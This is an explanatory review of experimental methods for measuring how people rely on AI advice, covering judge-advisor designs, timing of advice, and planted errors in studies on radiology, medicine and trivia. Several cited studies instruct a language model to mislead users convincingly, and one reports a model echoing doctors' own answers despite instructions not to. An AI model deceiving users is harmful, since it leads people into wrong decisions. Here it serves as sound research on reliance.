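# Measuring reliance on AI advice in randomized decision tasks

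## What reliance means and how an experiment can observe it

Reliance on AI advice is the extent to which people follow an AI system's recommendations when they make the final decision themselves. A doctor may see a suggested diagnosis next to a scan, and a loan officer may see a predicted chance of default. Either can accept the advice or overrule it. To measure reliance, psychologists and human-computer interaction researchers run experiments in which they give people cases to judge, control what advice each person sees, and compare the answers with those the same or similar people give without advice.

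In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran a simple version of such a trial. Each participant answers thirty short questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, choosing between two options for each and rating their confidence from 0 to 100%. The participant then sees one of the questions again, with a line of text from an AI assistant saying that option A is correct, and answers a second time. The assistant is built on a large language model (LLM), the technology behind ChatGPT.

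A second answer of A is not by itself evidence that the advice had any effect, because the participant might have chosen A anyway. How often that would happen depends on the question. Before the experiment, Jones and colleagues put all thirty questions to 90 undergraduates who saw no advice. On the easiest question 88% chose correctly, and on the hardest 19% did. An assistant that gave the right answer to the easiest question would therefore match about 88% of people's answers even if nobody read its advice. An assistant that gave the wrong answer to the hardest would match about 81%, which would look as if it had misled people who would have made the same mistake without it. To identify the advice's influence, a researcher needs to know what people would have answered without it, either from their own first answers or from a comparable group.

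### Behaviour and attitude

In this literature, reliance is a behavior. Over-reliance conventionally means following AI advice that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting AI advice that is right. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) traces this distinction to Parasuraman and Riley (1997), who described misuse and disuse as opposite failures in using automation. The 2025 paper's own definition of over-reliance also includes giving a system a task that the person should have kept. Most decision experiments cannot observe this because the experimenter has already settled who decides.

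Trust is an attitude. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) uses a definition of trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party. Researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. A questionnaire cannot replace the experiment, even though it is quick and cheap, because people's reported trust in a system too often differs from their reliance on it.

In a fact-checking study, *Show me the evidence* (2026), participants who reported more trust followed the AI's recommendations more often, with a correlation of 0.425. That leaves about 82% of the variation in agreement unexplained. When participants were grouped by the kind of explanation they saw, the correlation reached −0.35 in two of the groups, where more trusting people tended to agree with the AI less. In a third group, it was too weak to distinguish from zero. The positive overall correlation must therefore come from differences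 between the groups, and it is weak evidence that a more trusting individual will follow the AI more often.

Interviews with students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) turned up low trust together with high reliance: the students complained of invented facts, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics, and relied on AI systems all the same. Favourable ratings can also go with no change in behaviour. Participants in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) chatted with an LLM, chatted with another person or got no advice before deciding on a donation. They preferred the LLM's advice to the human's, yet donations did not differ across the three groups. (What the advisors actually recommended may be part of the reason.)

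Ibrahim and colleagues point out that people also act on advice to save time, reduce their workload, avoid risk or find out what a system can do. Someone in a hurry may accept a recommendation they doubt. Records of ordinary chatbot use show what users type next, but, as *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes, they reveal little about users' private beliefs or later decisions.

Automation bias is the systematic tendency to defer to a system's output because a system produced it, and to check it less than the case requires. It typically leads to an error of commission, in which the person acts on a wrong recommendation, sometimes despite having the information needed to reject it.

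Algorithm aversion is the tendency to discount an algorithm's advice more than a person's, particularly after seeing the algorithm make a mistake. Researchers call the opposite preference algorithm appreciation. An over-reliance rate alone does not establish bias or appreciation. People may follow wrong advice because they reached the same answer themselves, and an experiment can detect aversion only by comparing how people respond to the same advice from an algorithm and from a human.

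### From human advisors to language models

Researchers used the procedure of answering, seeing advice and answering again before they applied it to AI. Sniezek and Buckley (1995), in *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making*, introduced the judge-advisor system, in which a "judge" is responsible for the decision and an "advisor" only recommends. *The Consequences of Disregarding Advice in Judge-Advisor Systems* (Treffenstädt, 2017) explains that the motive was a gap in earlier research. Studies of group decisions looked at equal partners and studies of individual decisions left other people out, so neither described someone who takes a recommendation and remains responsible for the result.

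In *Taking advice*, Harvey and Fischer (1997) trained participants to a low, medium or high level on a judgment task, then stopped the feedback and made advice available. Even experienced participants took some advice from novices, which Harvey and Fischer interpreted as reluctance to reject help entirely. Participants also took more advice from advisors with more experience than themselves, and experienced participants took about twice as much advice on the most important judgments, apparently to share responsibility for a serious error. People thus follow human advisors for reasons besides the quality of the advice, and a reliance score combines the effects of all these reasons.

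Treffenstädt observes that in many of the studies that followed, the human advisor was often just a series of computer-generated numbers or answers saved from an earlier experiment. In *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions*, Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues (2023) reviewed 143 articles from 2006 to 2020. They describe a similarly sparse typical laboratory study, in which participants answer quantitative questions, see the opinion of one or more anonymous peers, and revise their estimates, usually within minutes.

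Researchers could therefore replace the human advisor with an algorithm by changing little more than the label on the numerical advice. In 2024, Baines, Dalal and colleagues applied the framework of the human-advice literature to 120 articles on AI advisors, including chatbots, in *Advice from artificial intelligence*.

Language models changed more than the advisor's label, because they can argue for their recommendations. Treffenstädt had complained that advisors in these experiments could not react to the judge. But in most of the experiments by Jones and colleagues, participants discussed the question with the assistant for up to five minutes before answering again, and these conversations persuaded them substantially more often than the one-line hint did. The judge-advisor design is the same, but the second answer now reflects both the recommendation and whatever the assistant said in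 its favour.

### What random assignment can show

Asking a person the same question twice shows whether their answer changed. To learn why it changed, researchers randomly assign people or cases to conditions, so that on average the conditions differ only in what the experimenter changed. They can randomize several features of the advice, each to estimate a different causal effect.

The most basic design varies access to advice. Some participants get advice and others get none, as in the donation experiment, and the difference between the groups' average results is the effect of having it. This average can hide changes that cancel out. If advice corrects ten wrong answers in a hundred and spoils ten right ones, accuracy is the same with and without it, even though the advice changed a fifth of the decisions.

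Varying the correctness of the advice shows whether people can tell right advice from wrong, an ability known as discrimination. Waiting for a real system to err makes this harder to measure, because the errors may cluster on hard cases, and people rely on advice more when a case is hard. Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021) documented this greater reliance on hard cases in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*. Their participants estimated the number of people in a photograph, saw another estimate, and estimated again.

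In their third experiment, Bogert and colleagues showed each participant the true count for half of the photographs and double the true count for the other half. Participants gave the wrong numbers less weight, moving a share of the distance towards the advice that was about 11 percentage points lower when the number was labelled as a crowd's and more than 14 points lower when it was labelled as an algorithm's. This is a modest reduction for an estimate that is off by a factor of two. It also seems to occur only on the easy photographs, because the interaction with difficulty in the reported regression is large enough to cancel it on the hard ones.

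An experiment can also set how often the assistant is right over a whole session, to test whether participants learn to adjust their reliance. Jones and colleagues assigned participants to an assistant that was right every time, half the time or never. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, the assistant that was always right persuaded them 67% of the time and the one that was always wrong 21%. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, which Jones and colleagues treat as no difference.

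Randomizing the source label while keeping the advice the same isolates the effect of believing that advice comes from an AI. In the first experiment by Bogert and colleagues, all 530 participants in the analysis saw the true count for each photograph as advice. One group read that it came from "an algorithm trained on 5000 images", and the other that it was the average guess of 5000 other people. The algorithm group moved about 11 percentage points further towards the advice on easy photographs, and the gap was 3.6 points wider on hard ones.

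A comparison between real advisors cannot support the same conclusion. Jones and colleagues found that participants followed LLM advisors 83% of the time and human advisors 65%, but the two groups of advisors also gave different advice. In the donation experiment too, the LLMs offered more facts than the human advisors and justified their recommendations more often. Such results measure the combined effect of who the advisor is and what the advisor writes. Participants may also not believe that their advisor is human. In the donation experiment, only 64% of those who chatted with a human thought that they had.

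The remaining feature is presentation. Experiments can keep the recommendation fixed and change only its form to see whether that affects what people do. For example, they can compare a hint with a conversation, or a recommendation alone with one that includes an explanation, an expression of uncertainty or a citation. According to the experiments collected in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, explanations can raise reliance without improving decisions, and citations can raise trust even when they support a claim poorly.

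Even with random assignment, advice on early cases can affect the first answers people give on later ones, which are supposed to show their unaided judgment. Bogert and colleagues found that their two groups' first guesses were equally accurate. Over all ten photographs, however, participants with algorithmic advice were more confident in their first guesses and spent less time on the task. Neither difference appeared on the first photograph, before anyone had seen advice, so the early advice had apparently changed how people approached later photographs.

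### What the field does in practice

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) is the most direct survey of current practice. Raees and Papangelis searched for work published from 2018 through 2025 and kept 22 peer-reviewed studies out of 729 results. All 22 scored whether reliance was right or wrong instead of only counting agreement.

In 20 of the 22 studies, the participants were lay people or crowd workers, who judged hotel reviews, identified birds, decided on loans or solved logic puzzles. The average study had about 309 participants. Half of the studies report recruiting lay people for tasks outside their expertise as a limitation. Twenty studies used sequential advice, which appears after the person's first answer. Four used concurrent advice, which appears together with the case, and two of those also used sequential advice. In seven studies, about a third,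 the researchers simulated the advice instead of using a working AI.

Part of this pattern follows from how Raees and Papangelis chose their studies. Several of the scores they were looking for require an answer given before the participant sees the advice, so their criteria favour sequential designs, which probably make up a smaller share of the wider literature. Simulating the AI system lets researchers decide exactly when the advice is wrong, though the errors may not resemble those of a real system. The use of crowd workers is a more serious weakness, because how an online participant treats a suggested bird species is weak evidence about how a radiologist treats a suggested diagnosis.

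Twenty of the studies also used questionnaires or other self-reports, so behavioural measures have mostly supplemented ratings rather than replaced them. Thirteen studies used behavioural measures of over-reliance, but only eight used them for under-reliance. A participant who ignores all advice never over-relies, so a fall in over-reliance alone does not show whether participants became better at telling good advice from bad or just less willing to follow any advice.

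Raees and Papangelis also found no agreement on what counts as appropriate reliance. Ten studies take what they call the traditional view, which considers the advice and the person's final answer but not their first answer. Another ten take the appropriateness view, proposed by Schemmer and colleagues in 2023, which scores only the cases where either the person's first answer or the AI's advice was right, but not both. The remaining two take the dominance view and assess whether the technology's influence on the decision was beneficial or harmful.

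A participant may answer wrongly, see the same wrong answer recommended, and keep it. This is over-reliance on the traditional view and "detrimental reliance" on the dominance view, but it does not count on the appropriateness view because the advice had no observable effect. In their appendix, Raees and Papangelis also define over-reliance as the share of initial disagreements in which a correct first answer turned wrong because of the advice. Two research teams could therefore score the same answers and publish different over-reliance rates, both correctly calculated, so anyone comparing rates across papers has to check first which cases went into the denominator.

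## Deciding when to ask for the person's own judgment

Researchers can ask the person who will see the advice for an unaided answer first, ask other people instead, or collect no unaided answers. This decision limits what they can compute afterwards. They can choose from four main procedures.

### Four procedures

In the sequential procedure, the person reads the case, answers, sees the advice and answers again. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) uses a typical version. Participants make a choice, rate their confidence and see a message from the AI. They then see the question again with their first choice filled in, and confirm or change it. With both answers, a researcher can count how often each person switches and check whether the switches are improvements. The first answer also lets the researcher compare the person's use of the advice with the best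 possible use, which *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) describes as optimally combining the information in the person's own prediction with the information in the AI's.

Sequential sessions take longer, and people may revise an answer just because they get a second look. On some trials in the abstention experiment, the message reads only "No advice available", and participants can still revise. How often they switch on these trials gives a rough estimate of how much revision would happen anyway. Careless first answers also make later advice look more influential than it is, so *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) offered participants a bonus for a correct answer both before and after the advice.

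In the concurrent procedure, the advice appears with the case and the person answers once. This is quick and resembles many deployed tools. A researcher can compute accuracy and agreement with the AI, separately for right and wrong advice. But there is no switching to count, as Raees and Papangelis point out, so the researcher cannot tell whether the advice influenced an answer or just happened to match it. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* also warns that people have less incentive to engage with the question, which can artificially raise over-reliance. That is a good objection if the study concerns people who try a problem before consulting an AI, but if the real tool displays its advice immediately, the higher rate may be the relevant one.

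Advice on request lets people, rather than the researcher, decide whether to see a recommendation, so it measures demand for advice. People probably ask more often on cases they find hard, so comparing accuracy on requested and unrequested cases does not isolate the effect of the advice. People can also want advice and fail to get it. In one part of the design in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), participants always see one AI's recommendation and can obtain another's by entering a code before a time limit. This lets the researchers distinguish people who never tried from people who tried and failed. Advice on request needs more cases than the other procedures, because advice that nobody opens yields no data on whether people would follow it.

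In the last procedure, researchers randomly assign some people to receive advice and others to work without it. Nobody has to commit to an answer before seeing advice, and the control group provides a baseline unaffected by the advice. However, the comparison shows only the average effect, so answers that advice corrected and answers that it made wrong can cancel out. Separate groups also require more participants, because differences in ability add noise that comparing each person with themselves would remove.

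### Does answering first change the final answer?

A first answer could affect the second in two ways. People may feel committed to what they said and resist both right and wrong advice. Or the first attempt may make them think harder, so that they reject mainly the wrong advice. *Thinking Twice* (2026) proposes a version of the second explanation for brain teasers, in which a first attempt exposes conflicts in people's reasoning and they then prompt a generative AI more to resolve them.

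Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, had 19 veterinary radiologists each check 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's output with the image, and eight saw it only after making a provisional diagnosis. The researchers balanced the groups for years of experience and previous work labelling data.

Radiologists' final diagnoses matched the AI's on 91% of findings when they saw its output immediately and on 89% when they saw it later. Most of this agreement was about absent findings, so it is more informative to look at the findings the AI flagged as present. Radiologists reported 71% of those when they saw the output immediately and 65% when they saw it later.

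The tool flagged a finding when its confidence reached 60%, so findings just below and just above this threshold should differ little except for the flag. In the immediate group, radiologists reported 20% of findings with AI confidence between 55% and 59%, and 48% of those between 60% and 65%. In the group that answered first, the figures were 25% and 40%. The flag had more influence when it came early. The same comparison can show the influence of advice in other studies that present it from the start, even if participants give no first answers.

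The radiologists who answered first rarely changed their diagnoses after seeing the AI's advice. They changed 70 of 10,560, and revised about 5% of those that initially disagreed with the AI's flags. On the findings with the most dependable correct answers, they were less accurate than the immediate group when the AI was right (94% against 96%) and more accurate when it was wrong (66% against 62%). This looks more like sticking to their first answers than being better at telling good advice from bad. Overall accuracy was 90% and 91%, a difference the study was too small to detect reliably. Average time per image was nearly identical.

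In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), the apparent benefit of judging first depends on which answers are compared. The researchers randomly assigned 150 lay participants to judge three criminal cases either before or after seeing an assessment from a supposed AI, which was wrong on the last case. On that case, 66% of those who judged first were correct before they saw the AI's assessment, against 37% of those who judged after seeing it. This gap measures the harm done by the wrong advice, because it compares unaided answers with answers given after the advice. Once the people who judged first had also seen the AI's assessment, their accuracy fell to 43%. Their remaining six-point advantage over the other group could easily be due to chance.

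A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, gave much the same result. Agudo and colleagues planted three errors in the AI's advice, and an accurate first judgment did not protect people from them. Of the people who judged first, 21% went along with at least one error, compared with 24% of those who saw the AI's advice first.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, studied 70 doctors who diagnosed written cases with a customized version of GPT-4. The researchers randomized whole sessions of up to five doctors to see the AI's opinion either before or after giving their own. Doctors scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from about 2 points in favour of AI second to 8 points in favour of AI first, so the order could still have an effect large enough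 to matter. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher.

Everett and colleagues used the first answers in the AI-second group, which scored 75%, as the score without AI, so they didn't need a third group. But doctors who know that help is coming may put less effort into a first answer than doctors who have to manage alone.

Their trial also exposed a problem specific to language models. Doctors in the AI-second group pasted their own answers into the system along with the case, and the model tended to repeat them despite an instruction to disregard them. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's list 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. The order therefore changed the advice as well as the doctors' response to it. To isolate the doctors' response, researchers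 should generate the advice without showing the model the doctors' answers.

Earlier experiments with lay participants also had mixed results. According to Fogliato and colleagues, Green and Chen (2019) found marginal gains in accuracy from asking people for their own judgment first, while a 2021 experiment by Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton found no difference. Overall, the evidence suggests that answering first can make people less responsive to advice, but gives little reason to expect a large change in final accuracy.

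### Is following early advice "anchoring"?

Fogliato and colleagues and Agudo and colleagues both interpret their results as anchoring, the tendency to start from an initial value and adjust too little. In the classic demonstration, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a rigged wheel before asking people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. People who saw the wheel stop at 10 estimated 25%, and people who saw it stop at 65 estimated 45%. The number appeared random, so it should have had no influence. AI advice, by contrast, usually contains information, so giving it some weight is reasonable.

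*Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?* (Collins, 2025) raises this objection to a 2022 study by Rastogi and colleagues. Crowd workers in the study saw an AI's predictions while predicting whether students would pass or fail a class. The researchers told them that the AI was 85% accurate and chose practice cases to match. In the main task, they then reversed eight of the AI's 36 predictions, which lowered its accuracy to 58%. Workers with 25 seconds per case rejected the reversed predictions more often than those with less time, and Rastogi and colleagues inferred that the extra time had helped them adjust away from the anchor.

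Collins replies that researchers observe only disagreement with the AI. Workers might start from the AI's answer and adjust it, or they might accept it unless they see a clear reason not to. On a pass-or-fail question, both processes lead to the same choice.

Accepting the AI's answer would also have been sensible given what the workers had been led to believe. Suppose a worker is right 60% of the time alone, the AI is right 85% of the time, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the AI is right with probability (0.85 × 0.40) / (0.85 × 0.40 + 0.15 × 0.60), or about 79%. If the AI were only 60% accurate, the probability would be 50%. Workers who followed the AI too often may therefore have reasoned sensibly from a false description of it.

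The order effect that Fogliato and colleagues measured still holds under Collins's argument, because both groups of radiologists had the same AI, but the argument leaves the cause open. The effect came mostly from findings that were not critical to the animal's health. Radiologists reported 76% of these when the AI flagged them from the start and 65% when the flag came later. For critical findings, the figures were 67% and 65%. The radiologists may have anchored more on the AI's flags for minor findings, or they may have chosen to save effort by accepting them. A person's own first answer may also act as an anchor, so asking for it first does not guarantee a neutral final judgment. "Order effect" is the safer description unless a study can separate these explanations.

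### Repeated exposure

Most experiments ask each person for many decisions, and the first encounter with an AI may differ from the thirtieth. People can learn when it fails, come to accept whatever it recommends, or stop paying attention. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 trials and found that only 51 examined such changes or effects that remained after the advice stopped. They recommend estimating four quantities at each point in a sequence of decisions:

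- The global effect compares people who have had advice on every decision so far with people who have never had it.
- The immediate effect compares people receiving advice for the first time with people who have never had it.
- The habituation effect compares people who have had advice throughout with people receiving it for the first time.
- The skilling effect compares people who have just lost advice after having it throughout with people who have never had it. A negative value means that they now decide worse alone.

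The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. If advice raises accuracy by eight points on first use and habituation then lowers it by five, the global effect is three points. Someone who measured only the global effect might conclude that the advice was weak, when the effect was small because people's use of the advice had changed.

Common designs can miss this. In a crossover design, each person works for one period with advice and another without it, in random order. This removes much of the noise from differences in ability, but people who start with advice may carry its effects into the period without it. In *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), the order was fixed. Participants judged four health claims with AI and then four without, and accuracy fell from 88.6% to 69.2% in the group that saw the AI's answer first. Losing the AI could explain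 the fall, but so could fatigue, practice or carry-over. Shuffling the claims does not separate these explanations, because the assisted trials still all come first.

Other trials decide at random, case by case, whether to show advice. In Wang and Baiocchi's model of growing automation bias, this biases the estimated global effect by −(1 − p)(2μ − 1)β in a long trial, where p is the share of decisions with advice, μ is the AI's accuracy, and β is the extra probability of agreeing with the AI after full exposure. With p = 0.5, μ = 0.8 and β = 0.2, the trial understates the benefit by six percentage points, because participants get only half the exposure they would under full deployment and their automation bias grows only half as much.

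Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" instead. Some participants always have advice, some never do, some start at staggered times, and others stop at staggered times. This design gives unbiased estimates of all four quantities if participants do not influence one another, but it splits participants among many schedules. In the same model with β = 0.2, it estimated the average global effect more accurately than case-by-case randomization only with about 175 participants or more. The median trial in their review had 89 participants. A small study that needs only the global effect would do better with two groups, one always advised and one never advised. The framework also assumes a fixed algorithm that gives a single recommendation, so it would need to be extended to cover a chatbot that adapts to its user.

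### Counting people and cases

Fogliato and colleagues collected more than 25,000 final diagnoses from only 19 people. A radiologist who tends to trust the AI will do so in case after case, so treating each diagnosis as an independent observation would make the results look far too precise. The researchers therefore calculated standard errors by resampling participants rather than individual diagnoses.

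When researchers assign people to groups, collecting m answers from each person multiplies the variance of a group average by roughly 1 + (m − 1)r, compared with the same number of independent answers. Here r is the correlation between answers from the same person. With 89 people, 28 answers each and a correlation of 0.1, the 2,492 answers give about as much information as 670 independent ones.

Answers to the same case are correlated too, because a misleading case misleads many people. Everett and colleagues' 254 completed cases came from 70 doctors and just six written vignettes, and their statistical model allowed for differences between doctors and between vignettes. Recruiting more doctors would have improved the estimate for those six vignettes, but testing whether the result holds for other patients would have required more vignettes.

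| Question | Suitable procedure | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| How often do individuals change their answers after advice? | Answer, advice, revised answer | The first answer may make people less willing to change |
| How do people decide when advice appears immediately? | Advice with the case, plus a group without advice | Individual changes of mind remain hidden |
| When do people seek advice? | Advice on request | People probably request it on harder cases |
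| Does access to advice improve average accuracy? | Separate randomized groups | It needs more people |
| Does the effect change with use or outlast the advice? | Staggered starts and stops | It needs many people on different schedules |

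## Planting wrong recommendations

If an AI gives the right advice on 19 cases out of 20, a participant who accepts everything scores 95%, and one who checks every recommendation and catches the error scores 100%. Only one case separates blind acceptance from good judgment, and a participant could get it right by luck. Researchers therefore plant errors by writing, selecting or inducing wrong recommendations, so that participants see enough of them.

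In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), participants solved reasoning puzzles and could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot right on some puzzles and wrong on others. According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, people who opened the chat in the first experiment followed right advice more than 90% of the time and wrong advice about 80% of the time. Without the second figure, the first might pass for good judgment.

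### Real errors or written ones

Using a system's real errors keeps the mistakes realistic, but the researcher can't choose which questions they occur on. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which a model had low confidence. The model was right on 46 and wrong on 76. People who saw its two leading candidate answers were more accurate than unaided people on the questions it got right, but not meaningfully more accurate on those it got wrong.

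Real errors sometimes do little damage. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), AI advice misled question-answering teams in only 1.7% of the cases where they had been right at first. Comparing this with the 80% in Shaw and Nave's experiment doesn't show that planted errors exaggerate the problem, because the two percentages have different bases. The 80% covers only wrong advice that people had asked for, while the 1.7% is a share of all the cases that teams initially had right.

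Researchers can also write the errors themselves or instruct a model to produce them. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes both methods for testing employees at work. In one example, the researchers tell GPT-4o Mini to mislead the user with a short, convincing explanation, and it attributes a heart sound to the wrong disorder. Without that instruction, it typically answers correctly. Instructing a model this way quickly produces errors for many questions, but they are somewhat less realistic.

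A compromise is to record real errors and replay them. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) began with a live model, which failed to respond to about 10% of requests. For their next four experiments, they saved three of the model's answers to each question and showed participants one at random.

### Which cases, and how plausible

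The cleanest way to allocate errors is to randomize which participants get right advice and which get wrong advice on each case, so that differences in difficulty between cases cancel out. A researcher who uses the AI's real errors cannot do this, because the advice on each case is fixed, and instead needs answers to the same cases from people who saw no advice.

Some of the wrong recommendations should be on easy cases. In *Misplaced Trust* (Suresh, Lao and Liccardi, 2020), 175 adults compared crowd sizes and identified similar-looking animals with the help of machine recommendations. They trusted wrong recommendations even on tasks that people mostly get right. Easy cases also reveal more about harm, because wrong advice cannot spoil many answers to a question that most people would have missed anyway.

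Hunter and colleagues advise planting mistakes that are not too obvious but are serious enough that missing them matters. Pretesting can help with both. For *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (2025), Freel, Pias and colleagues had 117 people rate 30 candidate errors as severe or not before studying an image classifier that raised false alarms. To test plausibility, a researcher could have people answer the questions without advice and see whether any give the planted answer.

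The recorded answers in Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments vary in quality. A crocodile on the bow of a film's pirate ship is believable to someone who has not seen the film. But one answer about an Italian comedy also names the wrong lead actress, which gives anyone who knows the film reason to doubt the rest. Another, that a cartoon turtle is green, is on the researchers' list of acceptable answers. A third describes a team's white and red uniform as white with blue trim, so a participant who copied only "white" would have been marked correct.

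### How much of the advice should be wrong

Whether an AI appears to help can depend on how much of its advice is wrong. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people solved about 46% of puzzles without the chatbot, 71% when it was right and 31% when it was wrong. If it is right with probability a, their average accuracy in percent is 71a + 31(1 − a), which equals the unaided 46% when a is 0.375. The chatbot would appear to add 5 percentage points if half its advice were wrong, and 21 if a tenth were. Researchers should report results for right and wrong advice separately so readers can calculate the average for an error rate closer to a real tool's.

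This calculation assumes that people follow advice equally readily at every error rate, and they probably don't. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 US adults watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams. The researchers randomly assigned them to see one, three or five failures, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then saw a summary that included the percentage of errors.

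Next, participants bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of 50 cents if it produced the intended diagram. A computer drew a random price, and anyone whose bid was at least that high paid the price and used the tool. Because the bid determines whether people buy but not what they pay, their best strategy is to bid what the chance is worth to them. Mean bids were 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five.

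People who expected the same success rates to continue and cared only about average winnings would have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents. The actual bids were lower and fell by only 6 cents instead of 20, so participants responded to the error rate only weakly. This benchmark is rough, because success now depended on the participant's own prompt as well as the tool.

Anthis and colleagues expected failures on easy diagrams to put people off more than failures on hard ones. Mean bids were 23 and 25 cents, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An exploratory analysis suggested that easy failures might matter more to people who rarely read or watch anything about AI. The bids measure whether people want to use a tool before they see its output, which is a different kind of reliance from following its advice. They don't measure whether people would notice that the output was wrong.

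Keeping the error rate realistic limits how much data each participant can provide on reactions to errors. Freel and colleagues planted one error among 14 images to resemble the accuracy of current systems, so each participant could react to at most one error. A higher error rate yields more reactions per person, but makes the AI less accurate than current systems.

### When nearly all the advice is wrong

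Marcoccia and colleagues used questions that their language model, Step 3.5 Flash, got wrong almost every time. Across five experiments, 3,132 people answered the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a football team's uniform. The researchers chose details that online text rarely mentions, so that a language model would be likely to invent an answer.

Participants could always write "I don't know" or leave the answer blank. Many reliance experiments force a choice, so they cannot show whether advice leads people to answer wrongly when they would otherwise have declined to answer.

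| Experiment | Payment for accuracy | Declined to answer, without AI / with AI | Correct, without AI / with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: live AI, on request (314 people) | No | 36% / 6% | Not reported |
| 1b: recorded answers, on request (310) | No | 44% / 3% | Not reported |
| 2: as 1b, with confidence ratings (812) | No | 17% / 1% | 28% / 10% |
| | Yes | 21% / 2% | 33% / 17% |
| 3: as 1b, with payment reminders (843) | No | 32% / 2% | 28% / 11% |
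| | Yes | 41% / 8% | 27% / 16% |
| 4: as 3, but advice appears automatically (853) | No | 35% / 1% | 27% / 7% |
| | Yes | 39% / 7% | 27% / 14% |

Access to the AI almost eliminated "I don't know" answers in every experiment, whether people asked for the advice or were just shown it. In the third experiment, without payment, the share of wrong answers rose from about 41% to 88%. Some of the increase came from people who would otherwise have declined to answer, but correct answers also fell by more than half, so the advice must also have led some people to answer wrongly when they would have been right without it. In the second experiment, average confidence without payment also rose, from 30 out of 100 without AI to 76 with it.

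In the payment conditions, participants earned 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. Under this rule, answering makes sense only if the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. Payment reduced requests for advice from 5.4 to 4.9 out of six questions in the second experiment and from 5.3 to 4.5 in the third. It also raised accuracy among people with AI by 5 to 7 percentage points in all three experiments that included payment.

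Payment did much less to restore "I don't know" answers. None of the three experiments supported the paper's prediction that AI access would weaken the effect of payment on declining to answer. People with AI still declined far less often than people without it. At the average rates in the third experiment, people would lose about 36 cents over six questions with AI and 3 cents without it under the payment rule.

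The fall in "I don't know" may have been sensible delegation, although Marcoccia and colleagues argue that it cannot have been because the advice was usually wrong. Participants had no evident way of knowing that this tool was unreliable. When the researchers tried three leading models on the same questions, all three failed on the hardest one but were often right on the others. Someone used to such models could reasonably expect good advice, and anyone who thinks an answer is 75% likely to be right should give it, even under the payment rule. The experiments clearly show that people say "I don't know" less often when an answer is available, but they give weaker evidence that people have stopped judging whether they know enough.

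These experiments also can't estimate the net effect of ordinary AI use. Nearly all the advice was wrong, so they measure the harm from bad advice but not the benefit from good advice. Marcoccia and colleagues say that they did not aim to estimate overall accuracy, and that nobody has tested whether "I don't know" answers decline as much when the AI is usually right.

### When the errors arrive

Two experiments on the timing of errors appear to disagree. In *The Trust Recovery Journey* (Kahr, Rooks and colleagues, 2024), 208 people judged 14 legal cases before and after seeing algorithmic advice. Reliance dropped after an early error but not significantly after a late one, and it recovered over time. Kahr and colleagues suggest that a run of good advice makes people more tolerant of a mistake. Freel and colleagues found that trust was lowest, at 2.72 on a five-point scale, when a severe error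 came last.

The difference may come from what the two studies measured. Freel and colleagues asked about trust once, after the final image, so people who saw a late error had no time to regain trust. Their result was also statistically clear only when participants played military operators, not social media moderators. Kahr and colleagues tracked reliance from case to case, which better indicates whether people follow the next recommendation.

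Errors can also affect responses to later advice. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023), as few as five confidently wrong predictions lowered trust over many later interactions. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL, 2025) reports that after a language model made a mistake on a trivia question, people's trust in it recovered far more slowly than their ratings of its answers' reliability. Researchers should therefore randomize the position of errors, unless they are studying timing. They should also analyse the first planted error separately, because it may have put people on guard by the time they meet later ones.

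### What participants are told, before and after

Telling people how accurate an AI is can change how much they rely on it. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), people tried to detect deception with a machine's help. They trusted its predictions more when they were told its accuracy, even if the stated accuracy was only 50%. This effect almost disappeared when the researchers explained the 50% as a frequency.

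Saying nothing about the AI's accuracy is not neutral either, because people bring expectations from other AI systems. A false figure is worse because, as Collins argued, following the advice may then be sensible. Researchers studying whether people use what they know about a system's reliability should give them an accurate figure, preferably as a frequency ("wrong on 3 of these 10 cases"). For studies of whether people can spot errors unaided, it may be better to give no figure and ask participants afterwards how accurate they thought the AI was.

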